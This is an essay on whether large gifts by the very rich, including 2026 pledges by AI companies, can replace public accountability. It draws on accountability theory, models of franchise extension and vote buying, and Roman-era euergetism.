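# Elite Benefaction as a Substitute for Accountability in a World of Concentrated AI Wealth

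## What it means for a rich benefactor to be accountable

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that may make large donations or pay groups of people directly, as it announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company behind ChatGPT, approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Gifts this large raise the question of whether the generosity of the very rich can replace the public's power to question, bind and remove them.

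A benefaction is a gift that a rich person, a firm or a ruler makes to a community without being legally required to. Benefactors have paid for grain, temples, libraries and hospitals for well over two thousand years. Some scholars suspect that these gifts reduce people's political voice, because people who depend on a benefactor either demand less of a say or have less power to use it. This is the substitution claim. The obvious reply is that a hospital treats its patients whoever paid for the building, and that a free clinic doesn't stop anyone from voting, suing or going on strike.

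### Standards, information and sanctions

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like about good government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and proposes a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum that hears its account, such as a parliament, court, auditor or superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Grant and Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), give a similar definition in their study of international organisations. Some people have a right to hold others to standards, to judge whether they met them, and to impose sanctions if they did not.

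Both definitions require standards, information and sanctions, and a benefactor can easily supply one without the others. A billionaire who lists every grant on a website supplies information, but Bovens does not count that as accountability, because no particular person has to read the list, ask about it or act on it. A crowd that threatens to burn down a rich man's house has a sanction, but Grant and Keohane would not count that either. The threat may restrain him, but accountability in their sense requires both sides to recognise the standards and the right of one side to judge the other.

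Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A check, such as a presidential veto, stops an act before it happens, whereas accountability, such as impeachment, comes afterwards, although the fear of it can restrain people in advance. For a foundation, a rule that two trustees must sign every grant is a check, while a court's power to dismiss a trustee for misusing the money is a form of accountability.

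Philanthropy is a borderline case under Bovens's definition of accountability. He requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and not be free to give whatever account it likes, but he allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Much of what large donors tell the public about their giving is voluntary. A reasonable test of whether a donor is obliged to report is whether anything happens if it stops.

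Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, but he prefers the softer word "consequences", which includes damage to reputation. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and whose public image and career collapsed under the publicity. Grant and Keohane also treat damage to reputation as a form of accountability. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops, the company had not necessarily broken any law, and the activists appealed to standards of fairness that no court was enforcing. Public criticism can therefore hold a donor accountable, though probably only weakly if the donor sells nothing to the critics and doesn't need their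 votes.

Accountability also depends on who gets to judge. Grant and Keohane describe two models: delegation, in which the powerful answer to those who gave them their power, and participation, in which they answer to those affected by their decisions. The World Bank answers fairly well to the governments that created and fund it but much less well to the poor people who live with its projects, which is why its officials and critics so often talk past each other. A rich benefactor is a harder case because nobody delegated the power. Grant and Keohane warn that people who look only for delegated authority will overlook power-holders such as multinational firms and private organisations.

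That leaves the affected public as the natural judge of a benefactor, but "affected" is vague. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys gasoline would deserve a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. Inside a town or a country, the law already settles who belongs to the public. When a fortune comes from customers all over the world and its gifts go to a few places, anyone who wants the public to hold the owner accountable has to say which public.

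### Voice, exit and living on someone's goodwill

Accountability is one tool people have against those with power over them. The usual names for the others, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship, such as by quitting a job, leaving a town or buying elsewhere. Voice means staying and speaking up to improve it. Political voice covers the forms of voice that can influence a decision, such as voting, organising, protesting, suing and bargaining.

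Hirschman sometimes pictured exit and voice as a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through exit no longer drives voice. Critics objected that people can do both, and Hirschman (2008) accepts in *Exit and voice* that the two are not mutually exclusive. A worker with another job offer may even complain more loudly. Voice usually takes more effort and nerve than exit, as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes, and people who have neither option are probably living under oppression. This matters for gifts that a person loses by leaving, such as a cheap house or a promised pension, because they make exit harder and leave the beneficiary with only voice to fall back on.

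People can have a voice in a company's giving without being able to hold the company accountable. A company that holds public meetings before it spends its charitable money lets people speak, and their advice may well improve the spending. But Bovens would classify the meetings as consultation, because the people attending cannot demand a justification afterwards or penalize the company for a bad one.

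The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the modern statement of the idea, rooted in Roman thought about slavery, that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power goes unused. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, and may live more comfortably than many free people, but only for as long as the master chooses to be kind. Pettit calls this condition domination, and philosophers call the tradition republican, in a sense unrelated to the American party.

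Charity fits the pattern well. In *Donation without Domination* (2018), Taylor quotes the political theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that people cannot treat their basic needs as optional, so those who cannot meet them alone come to depend on the charity of those who can. This argument applies however well the donor behaves. Blunt (2022) applies the republican criticism to today's best-known foundation in *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination*.

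The financier J.P. Morgan helped to rescue the banking system in the panic of 1907, and the public hailed him as the country's saviour. Over the next few years, according to Alfani's *Magnificence*, the power he had shown fed suspicion that a "money trust" controlled the nation's finances and might come to control its politics. Morgan had done nothing wrong in 1907, but people disliked having needed him. In 1913 the United States set up the Federal Reserve, a central bank, so that it would not again need the goodwill of private financiers.

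Republican theorists usually conclude that the state should support the poor, if possible through an unconditional payment that no official can refuse. Taylor's *Donation without Domination* instead proposes a competitive model, in which the state regulates and subsidises many private providers of help so that a poor person does not depend on a single patron. This is a serious answer because it identifies the problem as a lack of alternatives rather than private giving itself. But the model relies on recipients being able to leave one provider for another, so it needs a good number of givers of roughly comparable size. It therefore offers less protection as a few owners come to hold more of a society's wealth.

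### Four questions for a gift, a contract, a tax and a right

Domination depends on who can change the arrangement, which one can look up. Four questions cover most of what matters: who sets the amount, who chooses the use, who can withdraw the benefit, and who can enforce the arrangement. They apply equally to a Roman bathhouse and a block of AI shares. Suppose a town needs a clinic and a mine owner has the money for it. The town can get the same clinic, with the same beds and nurses, in four ways.

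| How the town gets its clinic | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the use? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: the owner pays by choice | The owner | The owner | The owner, for any money not yet handed over | Usually nobody, until the owner signs something binding |
| Contract: the miners' union bargains for it | Owner and union together | Owner and union together | Neither side alone before the contract ends, without paying for the breach | Either side, in court |
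| Tax: the council taxes the mine and builds it | The council | The council | The council, by a new vote | The authorities, against an owner who does not pay |
| Legal right: the law entitles residents to treatment | The legislature | The patient, within the treatments the law covers | The legislature, by changing the law | Any resident whom the clinic turns away |

The table makes some simplifications that matter later. A completed gift differs from a promised one because the town then owns the building and the owner cannot normally take it back. A single large endowment therefore leaves people less dependent than yearly cheques with the same total value. A donor can also turn a promise into something close to a contract by signing an agreement that a court will enforce.

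Taxes and rights move the decision to a legislature, so they score well only if the public can remove the legislators. Where an unelected ruler sets the tax and spends it, the answer to nearly every question in the tax row is "the ruler", and the residents are no better off than with the mine owner. A tax obliges the rich to pay, but residents also need a right that obliges someone to provide for them, because otherwise the government can hand out the proceeds as favours.

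Gifts are also less private than they look. Many countries give donors tax relief, so the public pays part of the cost of a gift whose purpose the donor chose. The political theorist Rob Reich has pressed this point, and the publisher's summary of his book *Just Giving* describes big philanthropy as power that is "largely unaccountable, often perpetual, and lavishly tax-advantaged". Sugin, in *Rhetoric and Reality in the Tax Law of Charity*, draws a different lesson from tax law. She argues that the money and control in charity are private, although lawyers and legislators talk of charity as if it were public, and that we should not expect it to solve the problems that governments can solve.

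Money also creates accountability to whoever provides it. Grant and Keohane call this mechanism fiscal accountability, in which a funder can demand reports from the body it funds and can cut off the money. It was fundamental to the rise of the English parliament in the seventeenth century, when the king needed money and parliament could refuse it. When the money comes from taxes, the elected chamber that votes it has this power over the officials who spend it, but when the money is a gift, the donor has the power, and the museum, university or town council that took the gift must explain itself to the donor.

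The Appropriations Clause of the American constitution guards against something like this inside government. It allows money to leave the Treasury only when a law provides for it, and Reich notes that one can read it as forbidding private donations to federal agencies altogether. An agency that could fund itself with gifts would have less reason to listen to Congress. Even if the gifts were generous and the agency's work excellent, elected representatives would have lost control over it.

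### Three versions of the substitution claim

The four questions describe an arrangement on paper. Finding out whether a gift makes people speak up less takes evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on what the substitution claim is taken to mean.

Gifts may lower the demand for voice. People in the mining town keep their votes, their union and their newspaper, but they use them less because life is tolerable and the owner seems decent. If so, complaints should return soon after the gifts stop, come through existing channels, and be loudest where people lost the most.

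Gifts may instead weaken people's ability to use voice. The council never had to raise a tax, so it has no revenue and no clerks. The union withered once the owner took over its sick fund, and the newspaper lived on the owner's advertisements. When the gifts stop, people will be angry but will achieve little. Protest is likely to be scattered and short, and many of those who can leave will probably do so. Any recovery is likely to take years, because people must first rebuild their organisations.

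Gifts may merely accompany power that the giver holds for other reasons. For example, a mine owner may control the jobs, the land and the police, and also pay for a clinic. Ending the gifts should then change very little, because the owner's control would still keep people quiet. People should speak up more when that control weakens, for instance when a second employer arrives, even if the clinic stays open.

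History is unlikely to fit these predictions neatly. Donors often cut their gifts in a slump, when the same people are losing their jobs, or to punish a strike, when a conflict is already under way. Protest that follows may therefore have other causes. People who have received something every year for a generation may also come to think of it as theirs. If they protest when it stops, they are enforcing a standard that the gift itself created, and the giving had made the benefactor more accountable. Low demand for accountability can also turn into lost power to demand it, since a union that nobody needs for twenty years may no longer exist when people need it again. Comparing places with and without gifts is therefore more informative than studying any one town.

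The donor's motive does not help us choose between the versions. Alfani distinguishes munificence, giving without expecting anything in return, from magnificence, the Renaissance habit of using private wealth for public benefit to show one's fitness to rule. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, discusses the company's gift in the context of its coming stock-market flotation and worsening public opinion of AI. Such observations concern why people give, but a calculated gift may fail to quiet voters and a sincere one may succeed.

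Four areas of history offer evidence. In Greek and Roman cities, rich citizens paid for buildings, festivals and food and received public honours in return, a practice historians call euergetism. In company towns, one employer owned most of the housing, shops and services and often ran the local government, so residents depended on the same employer that controlled the town. In the United States, the industrial fortunes of the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age paid for libraries, universities and foundations, but the public could still refuse such gifts. Reich (2018) recalls that John D. Rockefeller tried and failed to have Congress incorporate his foundation. Rentier states, which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue and little on taxes, come close to a natural experiment, because a fall in the world oil price can reduce what a government gives its people for reasons unrelated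 to domestic politics.

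## Why the powerful may give money instead of power

Rulers and owners who face angry people can give them money or some control over later decisions. Money is cheaper for the giver if the payments stop when the anger fades, and the recipients usually know that. Nineteenth-century European elites could have kept paying, but many extended the vote instead. Economists trying to explain this have worked out when gifts can replace rights and when they fail to.

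### Why people doubt promises of future money

Britain widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and most other Western countries made similar changes. The rich controlled these governments and agreed to the changes even though they could expect poorer voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they agreed because they feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise the poor a larger share.

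In their model, a small elite holds power over a poor majority. At the start of each year, everyone learns whether a revolt could succeed. In most years it could not, because the poor are scattered and the state is strong. In a bad year, such as one of depression or defeat in war, the poor could seize the elite's wealth, although the fighting would destroy part of it. The elite can then either keep power and pay the poor something out of taxes, or permanently give everyone the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt. In years when a revolt could not succeed, the elite pays nothing because the poor cannot force it to.

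The elite can hand over only so much in a single year, because above some tax rate the rich would move their capital out of the state's reach. If the poor want more than that, the elite has to promise payments in later years, when it will be free to break its word. This creates a commitment problem, because people find it hard to believe a promise that its maker can drop once the pressure has passed. In the model, the vote solves this problem because the poor majority then sets the tax every year, even when the elite is under no pressure.

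### A worked example

In the mining town example, suppose that residents could seize the mine in some years, and that in those years the owner pays each household a gift, T. Each year has a chance q of being one of these threatening years. Households care a little less about the future than the present, so a payment next year is worth a fraction b of the same payment today.

A household in a threatening year gets T now and can expect qT on average in every later year. Adding these up, with later years discounted, the gifts are worth

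T(1 − b(1 − q)) / (1 − b)

A permanent right to T, payable every year whether or not anyone is angry, is worth

T / (1 − b)

With T = 10 and b = 0.9, the right is worth 100. The gifts are worth 55 if threats come in half of all years, but only 19 if threats come in one year out of ten. Suppose a revolt would be worth 50 to the household after counting the damage. If the household expects q to be above about 0.44, it will take the gifts, and the owner keeps control. If it expects q to be lower, it will refuse them, and the owner must concede the right or lose the mine.

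| What a revolt is worth | Threat in half of all years (gifts worth up to 55) | Threat in one year in ten (gifts worth up to 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Revolt, whatever the owner offers | Revolt, whatever the owner offers |
| 70 | Owner concedes the right | Owner concedes the right |
| 50 | Gifts are enough | Owner concedes the right |
| 15 | Gifts are enough | Gifts are enough |
| 0 | Owner offers nothing | Owner offers nothing |

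The last two rows matter most for the rich of the future, because machines that replaced workers and soldiers would push a society down this table. Once the value of revolt falls below 19, the owner never has to concede a right, even to people who will seldom threaten him again. His gifts shrink too, because he pays only enough to keep the peace. When a revolt is worth 50 and threats are frequent, he has to pay about 9.1 in each threatening year. When it is worth 15, he has to pay about 2.7.

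Rising inequality has the opposite effect. A successful revolt brings more when the elite is richer, and Acemoglu and Robinson find that gifts then fail to prevent revolt in a wider range of cases. If a few people own very valuable AI companies, everyone else could therefore have more to gain from a revolt but be less able to carry one out. The model gives no general answer about which effect is larger.

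Gifts can also make the arrangement less valuable to households by weakening their organisation. Acemoglu and Robinson treat q as fixed and read a high q as a sign that the poor are well organised. Suppose instead that the owner's gifts weaken the union, so that threats that used to come every other year now come once in ten. The owner has not changed his terms, but the value of the arrangement has fallen from 55 to 19. Households that accepted it because they had a strong union have lost most of its value, and they will find out only when they have to wait a decade for the next payment.

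The example assumes that households forget broken promises. If they could punish elites for a bad record, promises would be somewhat easier to believe, and Acemoglu and Robinson show that elites could then avoid sharing the vote in more cases, though not in all. The model also assumes that the vote, once extended to everyone, is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen but think it is hard to shut people out again once they have parties to defend them.

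The right may also be worth less than 100. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues) finds that democracy doesn't uniformly reduce inequality after taxes and transfers, and that inequality tends to rise after democratisation where land ownership is very unequal. If the town's new council could extract only 4 a year from the owner, the right would be worth 40, and households for whom a revolt is worth 50 would not accept it.

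Delay is a harder problem. Suppose threats are rare and the households expect the owner to concede the right at the next one. A gift of 10 now, plus that expectation, is worth about 57 to them, which is more than a revolt is worth, so they go home. But at the next threat the owner has the same reason to pay again and put them off, and households who foresee this will not go home in the first place. The rule that rare threats lead straight to rights therefore fails in this example, and the threshold is best read as a tendency. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their original result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a reply to that correction.

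### Gifts that depend on how people vote

The mine owner in the example wants only peace. Other givers want something specific in return, most obviously votes. Hanusch and Keefer report that in surveys of more than 20,000 people across 17 African countries in 2005 and 2006, 19% said somebody had offered them a gift in the last election.

Where the ballot is secret, a voter can take the bag of food and vote for the other side. In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) explains why gifts can still win votes by looking at the people who hand them out. A political machine, meaning a party that trades favours for votes, relies on local workers who live among the voters and know their families. They can often guess how someone voted from how he talks, whom he drinks with and whether he looks them in the eye. The voter knows this and knows he will need help again next year, so he has a reason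 to vote for the machine.

Stokes treats the exchange as a game that the party and the voter play repeatedly. The party would like the vote without paying for it, and the voter would like the gift without voting as told, but both keep to the bargain because they expect to deal with each other again. In the mining town, roughly, a voter who gets 10 every year stands to lose 90 if the party catches him and stops the gifts from next year. His expected loss from voting his conscience is 45 if he has an even chance of being caught, but only 0.9 if the chance is one in a hundred, which leaves him free to vote as he likes.

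The name "perverse accountability" fits because a political machine uses standards, information and sanctions to hold voters to account for their votes, although elections are supposed to let voters hold parties to account.

Stokes derived predictions about the party's ability to monitor voters and about voters' incomes and political views, and data from Argentina broadly fit them. Poorer people were more likely to have received something from a party, as expected if a small gift matters more to them. So were people in smaller places, where it is easier to know what neighbours are doing. Survey answers probably understate the practice, since few people like admitting to it. Receiving a gift also does not prove that the voter changed sides.

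The power to withdraw a gift therefore hinders an owner trying to end a revolt, because it makes a promise of future money harder to believe. A political machine needs that power, because a benefit that nobody can withdraw gives nobody a hold over the voter. More generous or more regular gifts would calm a revolt, but they would strengthen the machine because voters would have more to lose. Voters escape its hold if the party cannot find out how they voted, or if they receive the benefit whatever they do.

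Nineteenth-century elites understood that they could concede the vote and still keep much of their power if they knew how their tenants voted. All German men over 25 had the vote after 1870, but Acemoglu and Robinson note that landlords controlled rural voting and that parliament could not appoint ministers. In Britain, bribery and intimidation of voters continued until Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and a law against corrupt practices in 1883.

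### Did fear of revolt widen the vote?

Some politicians admitted that it did. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought the 1832 reform to Parliament, opposed universal suffrage and told his colleagues, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson also use their theory to explain Germany, where the elite introduced a welfare state and kept control even though the country had the largest socialist party in Europe. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, widened the vote. This fits the model, in which a permanent threat makes promises of future payments believable. But the evidence comes from a small number of countries, which Acemoglu and Robinson already knew about when they built the theory.

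Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad to measure rulers' fear of revolution at home, reasoning that an uprising in Paris would alarm the king of Denmark and encourage his subjects. They collected 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and built their main measure from the 16 largest. They compared this measure with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and with the timing of suffrage reforms in a wider group of 21. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and with 75% higher odds of a reform.

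Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms, but the link between the two remained when Aidt and Jensen allowed for shocks common to all countries and for the number of prominent liberal writers in each. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole link. This is good evidence that fear moved elites to reform. It is weaker evidence about the choice between money and power, because Aidt and Jensen deliberately left payments to the poor out of their model.

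*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) examines how unrest affected support for parliamentary reform in England. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in what became known as the Swing riots. The riots fell between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. Using a map of 2,818 riots, Aidt and Franck counted those within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats won by the pro-reform Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points.

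The design has several strengths. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots also spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck could use travel time from the first outbreak to separate the riots' effect from that of local politics. They credit the riots with about half of the reformers' gain, from 42.9% of seats to 56.6%. By their figures, the riots raised the share to 48.1%, which is closer to two-fifths of the gain, though their other methods give much larger effects.

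Still, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The 1832 Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and most of the new voters were people of some property. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in their model, giving the vote to a minority does not work as a commitment, because the poor still cannot set the tax. They suggest adding a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reform. A simpler reading is that the elite used the vote to appease people who might have led a revolution and left the rest without it. Aidt and Franck (2019) later studied a Commons vote on the same bill in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* They find that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, and that some members wanted extra seats for their county.

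The theory's most distinctive claim is that people who frequently threaten the powerful get fewer rights. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Russia, where the tsar created elected local assemblies in 1864 and fixed how many seats peasants would have in each district. Across 365 districts, peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863. This result is impressive because most other theories predict the opposite.

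But the same study undermines the reason behind it. If frequent unrest makes elites keep paying, unrest should raise spending most in places without assemblies, where nothing else forces them to pay. Dower and colleagues looked at the growth of rural schools and found that unrest had a more negative effect in those places, which suggests that a restless public can't count on generous gifts. Perhaps the authorities disliked giving seats or schools to troublemakers.

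In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) doubts that elites choose democracy as deliberately as these accounts imply, and argues that autocrats' mistakes often trigger democratization.

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers a rival explanation, in which the elite extends the vote by choice and for its own benefit. When few people can vote, politicians win by handing out favours to those who might switch sides. As the electorate grows, favours are spread too thinly to win elections, and politicians do better by offering things that everyone can use. Members of the elite who get no favours may therefore vote to widen the franchise even without any threat from below.

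British spending fits Lizzeri and Persico's account quite well. Poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the vote was a promise to redistribute. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. But Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge that direct taxes rose after 1870 and payments to the poor grew after the 1890s, and they regard their account as a complement to the revolt theory.

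Their explanation does not depend on anyone's ability to revolt, so it could still apply where the value of revolt is close to zero. But it requires many rich people who lose from favouritism and use the same services as everyone else. London's epidemics gave the rich a reason to support public services because, as William Farr wrote in 1838, they started in the poor east end and went on to kill people in the west. A handful of owners who had their own doctors, water and guards, and could get whatever favours they wanted from politicians, would have much less reason to share the vote.

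## Public promises, honours and crowds in Greek and Roman cities

Nineteenth-century British elites could choose between paying the poor and giving them the vote, but in Greek cities under the Roman Empire, poor male citizens could already vote and the rich still gave. During the first two centuries AD, wealthy families in what is now Turkey gave their cities temples, baths, festivals, olive oil and cash on a larger scale than the region saw before or afterwards. Historians call this kind of public giving euergetism, and they disagree about how it affected the political voice of the people who received the gifts.

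Each city had a council and an assembly. The council had come to consist of rich men who sat for life, partly because Roman rules encouraged it. The assembly voted on decrees and was open to male citizens, in practice mostly craftsmen and traders. A Roman governor oversaw both and could intervene if a city wasted its money or rioted. The rich drew most of their income from farmland, so the tenants and slaves who produced their wealth lived largely outside the town and probably benefited little from the gifts.

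### From a promise to an inscription

In AD 104 Gaius Vibius Salutaris promised the assembly of Ephesus, one of the largest cities in the region, a gift. He was a Roman of the equestrian order, the rank below senator, and had managed customs dues and tax grain in Sicily. The documents recording the gift filled 568 lines of Greek on a wall of the theatre. Universidad Pablo de Olavide's *Caius Vibius Salutaris Foundation* reproduces them with an English translation.

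Salutaris promised 20,000 denarii, nine statues of the goddess Artemis (one gold, eight silver) and twenty silver images of the emperor, his wife and various Roman and Ephesian institutions. He had drafted the terms himself and asked the council and assembly to ratify them. The governor and his deputy wrote letters of support and set a fine for anyone who broke the terms. The council and people then passed a decree accepting the gift and rewarding Salutaris with a golden crown, announced at assembly meetings, and statues of himself in the temple of Artemis and the most prominent places in the city. They explained that cities should honour generous men partly to encourage others to rival them.

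Payment began the same year. Salutaris kept the 20,000 denarii and promised 9% interest, or 1,800 denarii a year, to be shared out on the birthday of Artemis. Every councillor who came to the temple got one denarius. A lottery gave nine asses, about half a denarius, to 250 ordinary citizens from each of the six tribes into which the citizen body was divided. For every regular assembly meeting, temple officials and young men also had to carry the statues Salutaris had donated into the theatre and set them above the seats of the groups they represented.

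Zuiderhoek (2008), in *On the Political Sociology of the Imperial Greek City*, argues that donors made their promises in the assembly and then negotiated and defended the terms there. His best example is from Oenoanda, a small city in south-west Asia Minor, where Julius Demosthenes founded a festival in about AD 124. The citizens decided to send envoys to the governor about the festival's tax exemption, to choose those envoys in the assembly, and to bring all the arrangements back to the assembly for confirmation.

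Kokkinia (2019), in *A Roman Financier's Version of Euergetism*, thinks that Salutaris had much more control over his gift. Earlier translators understood him to promise the capital to the city "whenever it was wanted", which sounds as if the Ephesians could ask for it. Kokkinia points out that, grammatically, Salutaris is the one who wants. He would hand over the money when he wished, and until then he could lend it out at any rate he could get. Lalla of Tlos was more generous. She promised her city 12,500 denarii and paid the interest herself, so that the city need not appoint lenders and debt collectors.

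Even on Kokkinia's reading, Salutaris could not freely abandon his promise. If he died before handing over the capital or assigning land to produce the interest, his heirs would owe the full 20,000 denarii and any interest due. The terms bound the city even more strictly. Any citizen or official who proposed changing them would owe 25,000 denarii to Artemis and another 25,000 to the emperor's treasury, a total of two and a half times the endowment.

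### Dio's portico

Around AD 100 the famous orator Dio Chrysostom proposed to give his home city of Prusa, now Bursa, a portico, a roofed colonnade along a street or square. Clearing the site meant demolishing workshops, including a smithy, and his rich rivals made sure that the assembly heard about it. Zuiderhoek notes that this was a clever line of attack because the assembly was full of craftsmen. Dio complained that people mourned a few ugly sheds as if someone had damaged the Parthenon. He defended the project in three of his surviving speeches, and the quarrel eventually drew in the Roman governor.

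Pliny the Younger, who governed the province from about 110, described a later stage in his letters to the emperor Trajan. Dio wanted the city to take over a building whose construction he had supervised, possibly part of the same scheme. An opponent demanded that he first account for the work, and hinted at treason by adding that Dio had buried his wife and son in a complex that held a statue of the emperor. Trajan dismissed the hint but ordered an examination of the accounts, remarking that Dio had not refused one and had no right to.

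Dio, as a benefactor, faced all three parts of accountability. His fellow citizens had standards for what he could demolish, his enemies gathered information, and a higher authority could make him show his accounts. But the assembly could not order the audit by itself. The audit also depended on Dio's rivals wanting one and a Roman emperor agreeing to it.

### How much did the rich give?

The usual picture of a benefactor as the man who kept his city running depends on what historians long believed, that imperial taxes had left cities too poor to pay for baths and temples without private gifts. If so, cities would have depended heavily on their donors, like a mining town whose council never learned to raise a tax.

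Zuiderhoek (2006), in *Citizens, elites and benefactors*, collected more than 500 gifts recorded in inscriptions from Roman Asia Minor between the first and fourth centuries. Their number peaked around the middle of the second century, dipped towards its end, recovered briefly and then declined from about 220. Using a selection of the most expensive gifts on record, he estimated that the elite of a typical city spent a few percent of its total yearly income on generosity. 増永 (2012), in *Arjan Zuiderhoek, The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*, a review of the book that grew out of this research, gives the range as about 3% to 5%.

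Zuiderhoek chose the expensive gifts deliberately. In a later chapter, *The size and nature of gifts* (2009), he stresses that the share stays small even when the calculation includes some of the largest known gifts, so a more typical sample should make it smaller. The calculation's weakness is that it misses gifts never recorded in inscriptions. Dinners and emergency grain left fewer traces than large buildings, and nobody knows how much they would add.

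Gifts also paid for less than they seem to. Most donations to public buildings were partial, such as a few columns for a temple, a restoration or some decoration, and the city probably often paid the rest. Zuiderhoek constructed a budget for an average city with no benefactors. According to 増永, this city spends 50,000 denarii a year, and taxes cover 30% to 60% of that. Zuiderhoek expected public land and similar sources to provide the rest, and concluded that such a city could have paid for its normal services without gifts.

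A city with its own tolls, market dues and land still has revenue to argue about and officials to blame, and it can keep running if a donor stops giving. Gifts in these cities therefore probably didn't weaken political voice by depriving local government of revenue.

The budget is a model, though, and 増永 objects that the book names no actual city that fits it. A rich port and a small inland town may have had very different finances. Kuhn, in a review with the same title, finds the overall argument persuasive but complains that several steps are hypothetical and that it generalises from too few concrete cases.

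Averages also obscure how much the richest donors gave. A councillor needed a fortune of at least 100,000 sesterces, or 25,000 denarii, and Salutaris's endowment was worth four-fifths of that minimum. Zuiderhoek found that a small fraction of the founders of such endowments provided most of the money, and that the largest donors also held the most important offices. A city could probably have managed without benefactors as a class but still have found it hard to refuse one particular family.

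### Why did they give?

Explanations of euergetism differ mainly on whether the recipients mattered. A.H.M. Jones, writing in 1940, described cities with empty treasuries and fading assemblies, where the rich filled the gap. Paul Veyne's *Le pain et le cirque* (1976), which made euergetism a subject in its own right, put more weight on the givers' motives. Veyne thought notables gave because giving expressed how far they stood above everyone else, and because they enjoyed it. He explicitly rejected the idea that gifts were a device for keeping the masses out of politics. Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek, in *Benefactors and the Polis, a Long-Term Perspective*, object that this makes euergetism one-sided, with the rich giving to a passive crowd.

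Veyne dated the rule of rich notables to the early Hellenistic period, after the conquests of Alexander the Great. Philippe Gauthier disputed this in 1985, arguing that wealthy citizens of that time still gave within a framework of public service, and that cities reserved the title of benefactor for outsiders. In his account, giving became what he called a system of government only from the second century BC, as Rome moved into the Greek world and the Greek kingdoms declined. If he is right, rich citizens had been giving for a long time before they came to dominate their cities, so gifts alone cannot explain their dominance.

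Zuiderhoek argues that gifts made the rule of the rich look legitimate. He borrows a test from the political theorist David Beetham, who holds that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, when rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and when the ruled show their consent. Roman law supplied the rules. Greeks had believed for centuries that virtue justified power and that a rich man proved his virtue by serving his city. In Zuiderhoek's view, citizens publicly consented to the arrangement when they voted a donor a statue or cheered him.

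The last step is the most doubtful. People cheer for many reasons, including the hope of another gift, and praising the rich evidently didn't keep the people of Prusa from speaking out against them. When the assembly was furious about corruption among the rich, Dio reminded the people in a speech that they often praised those same rich men all day long, calling them "saviours" and "nourishers".

The dates also fit poorly with a simple version of the substitution claim. Gifts were most abundant in the same two centuries for which there are reports of conflict between council and people at Sardis, Smyrna, Tarsus, Nicaea, Prusa and elsewhere. Zuiderhoek argues that conflict encouraged giving, because the gap between rich and poor was widening and the rich wanted to ease tensions. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of the gifts hard to judge, since nobody knows how much worse the conflict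 would have been without them.

Gifts dried up after 220, and assemblies seem to have faded in the same century. If the gifts had been keeping people quiet, complaints should have grown louder instead. Zuiderhoek attributes part of the decline in giving to a more centralised empire, in which local stability mattered less to those in charge. The same centralisation could have left assemblies with less to decide. On this evidence, giving and popular politics probably both depended on cities running their own affairs.

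### Votes, handouts and locked endowments

Assemblies under Rome could make real decisions. At Cyzicus in AD 37, the assembly told magistrates to draft a decree, then debated and passed it at a later meeting. At Smyrna under the emperor Hadrian, the people, rather than the council, elected the city's treasurers. Many historians still see the assemblies as rubber stamps, because councillors controlled the lists of candidates and only the rich could hold office.

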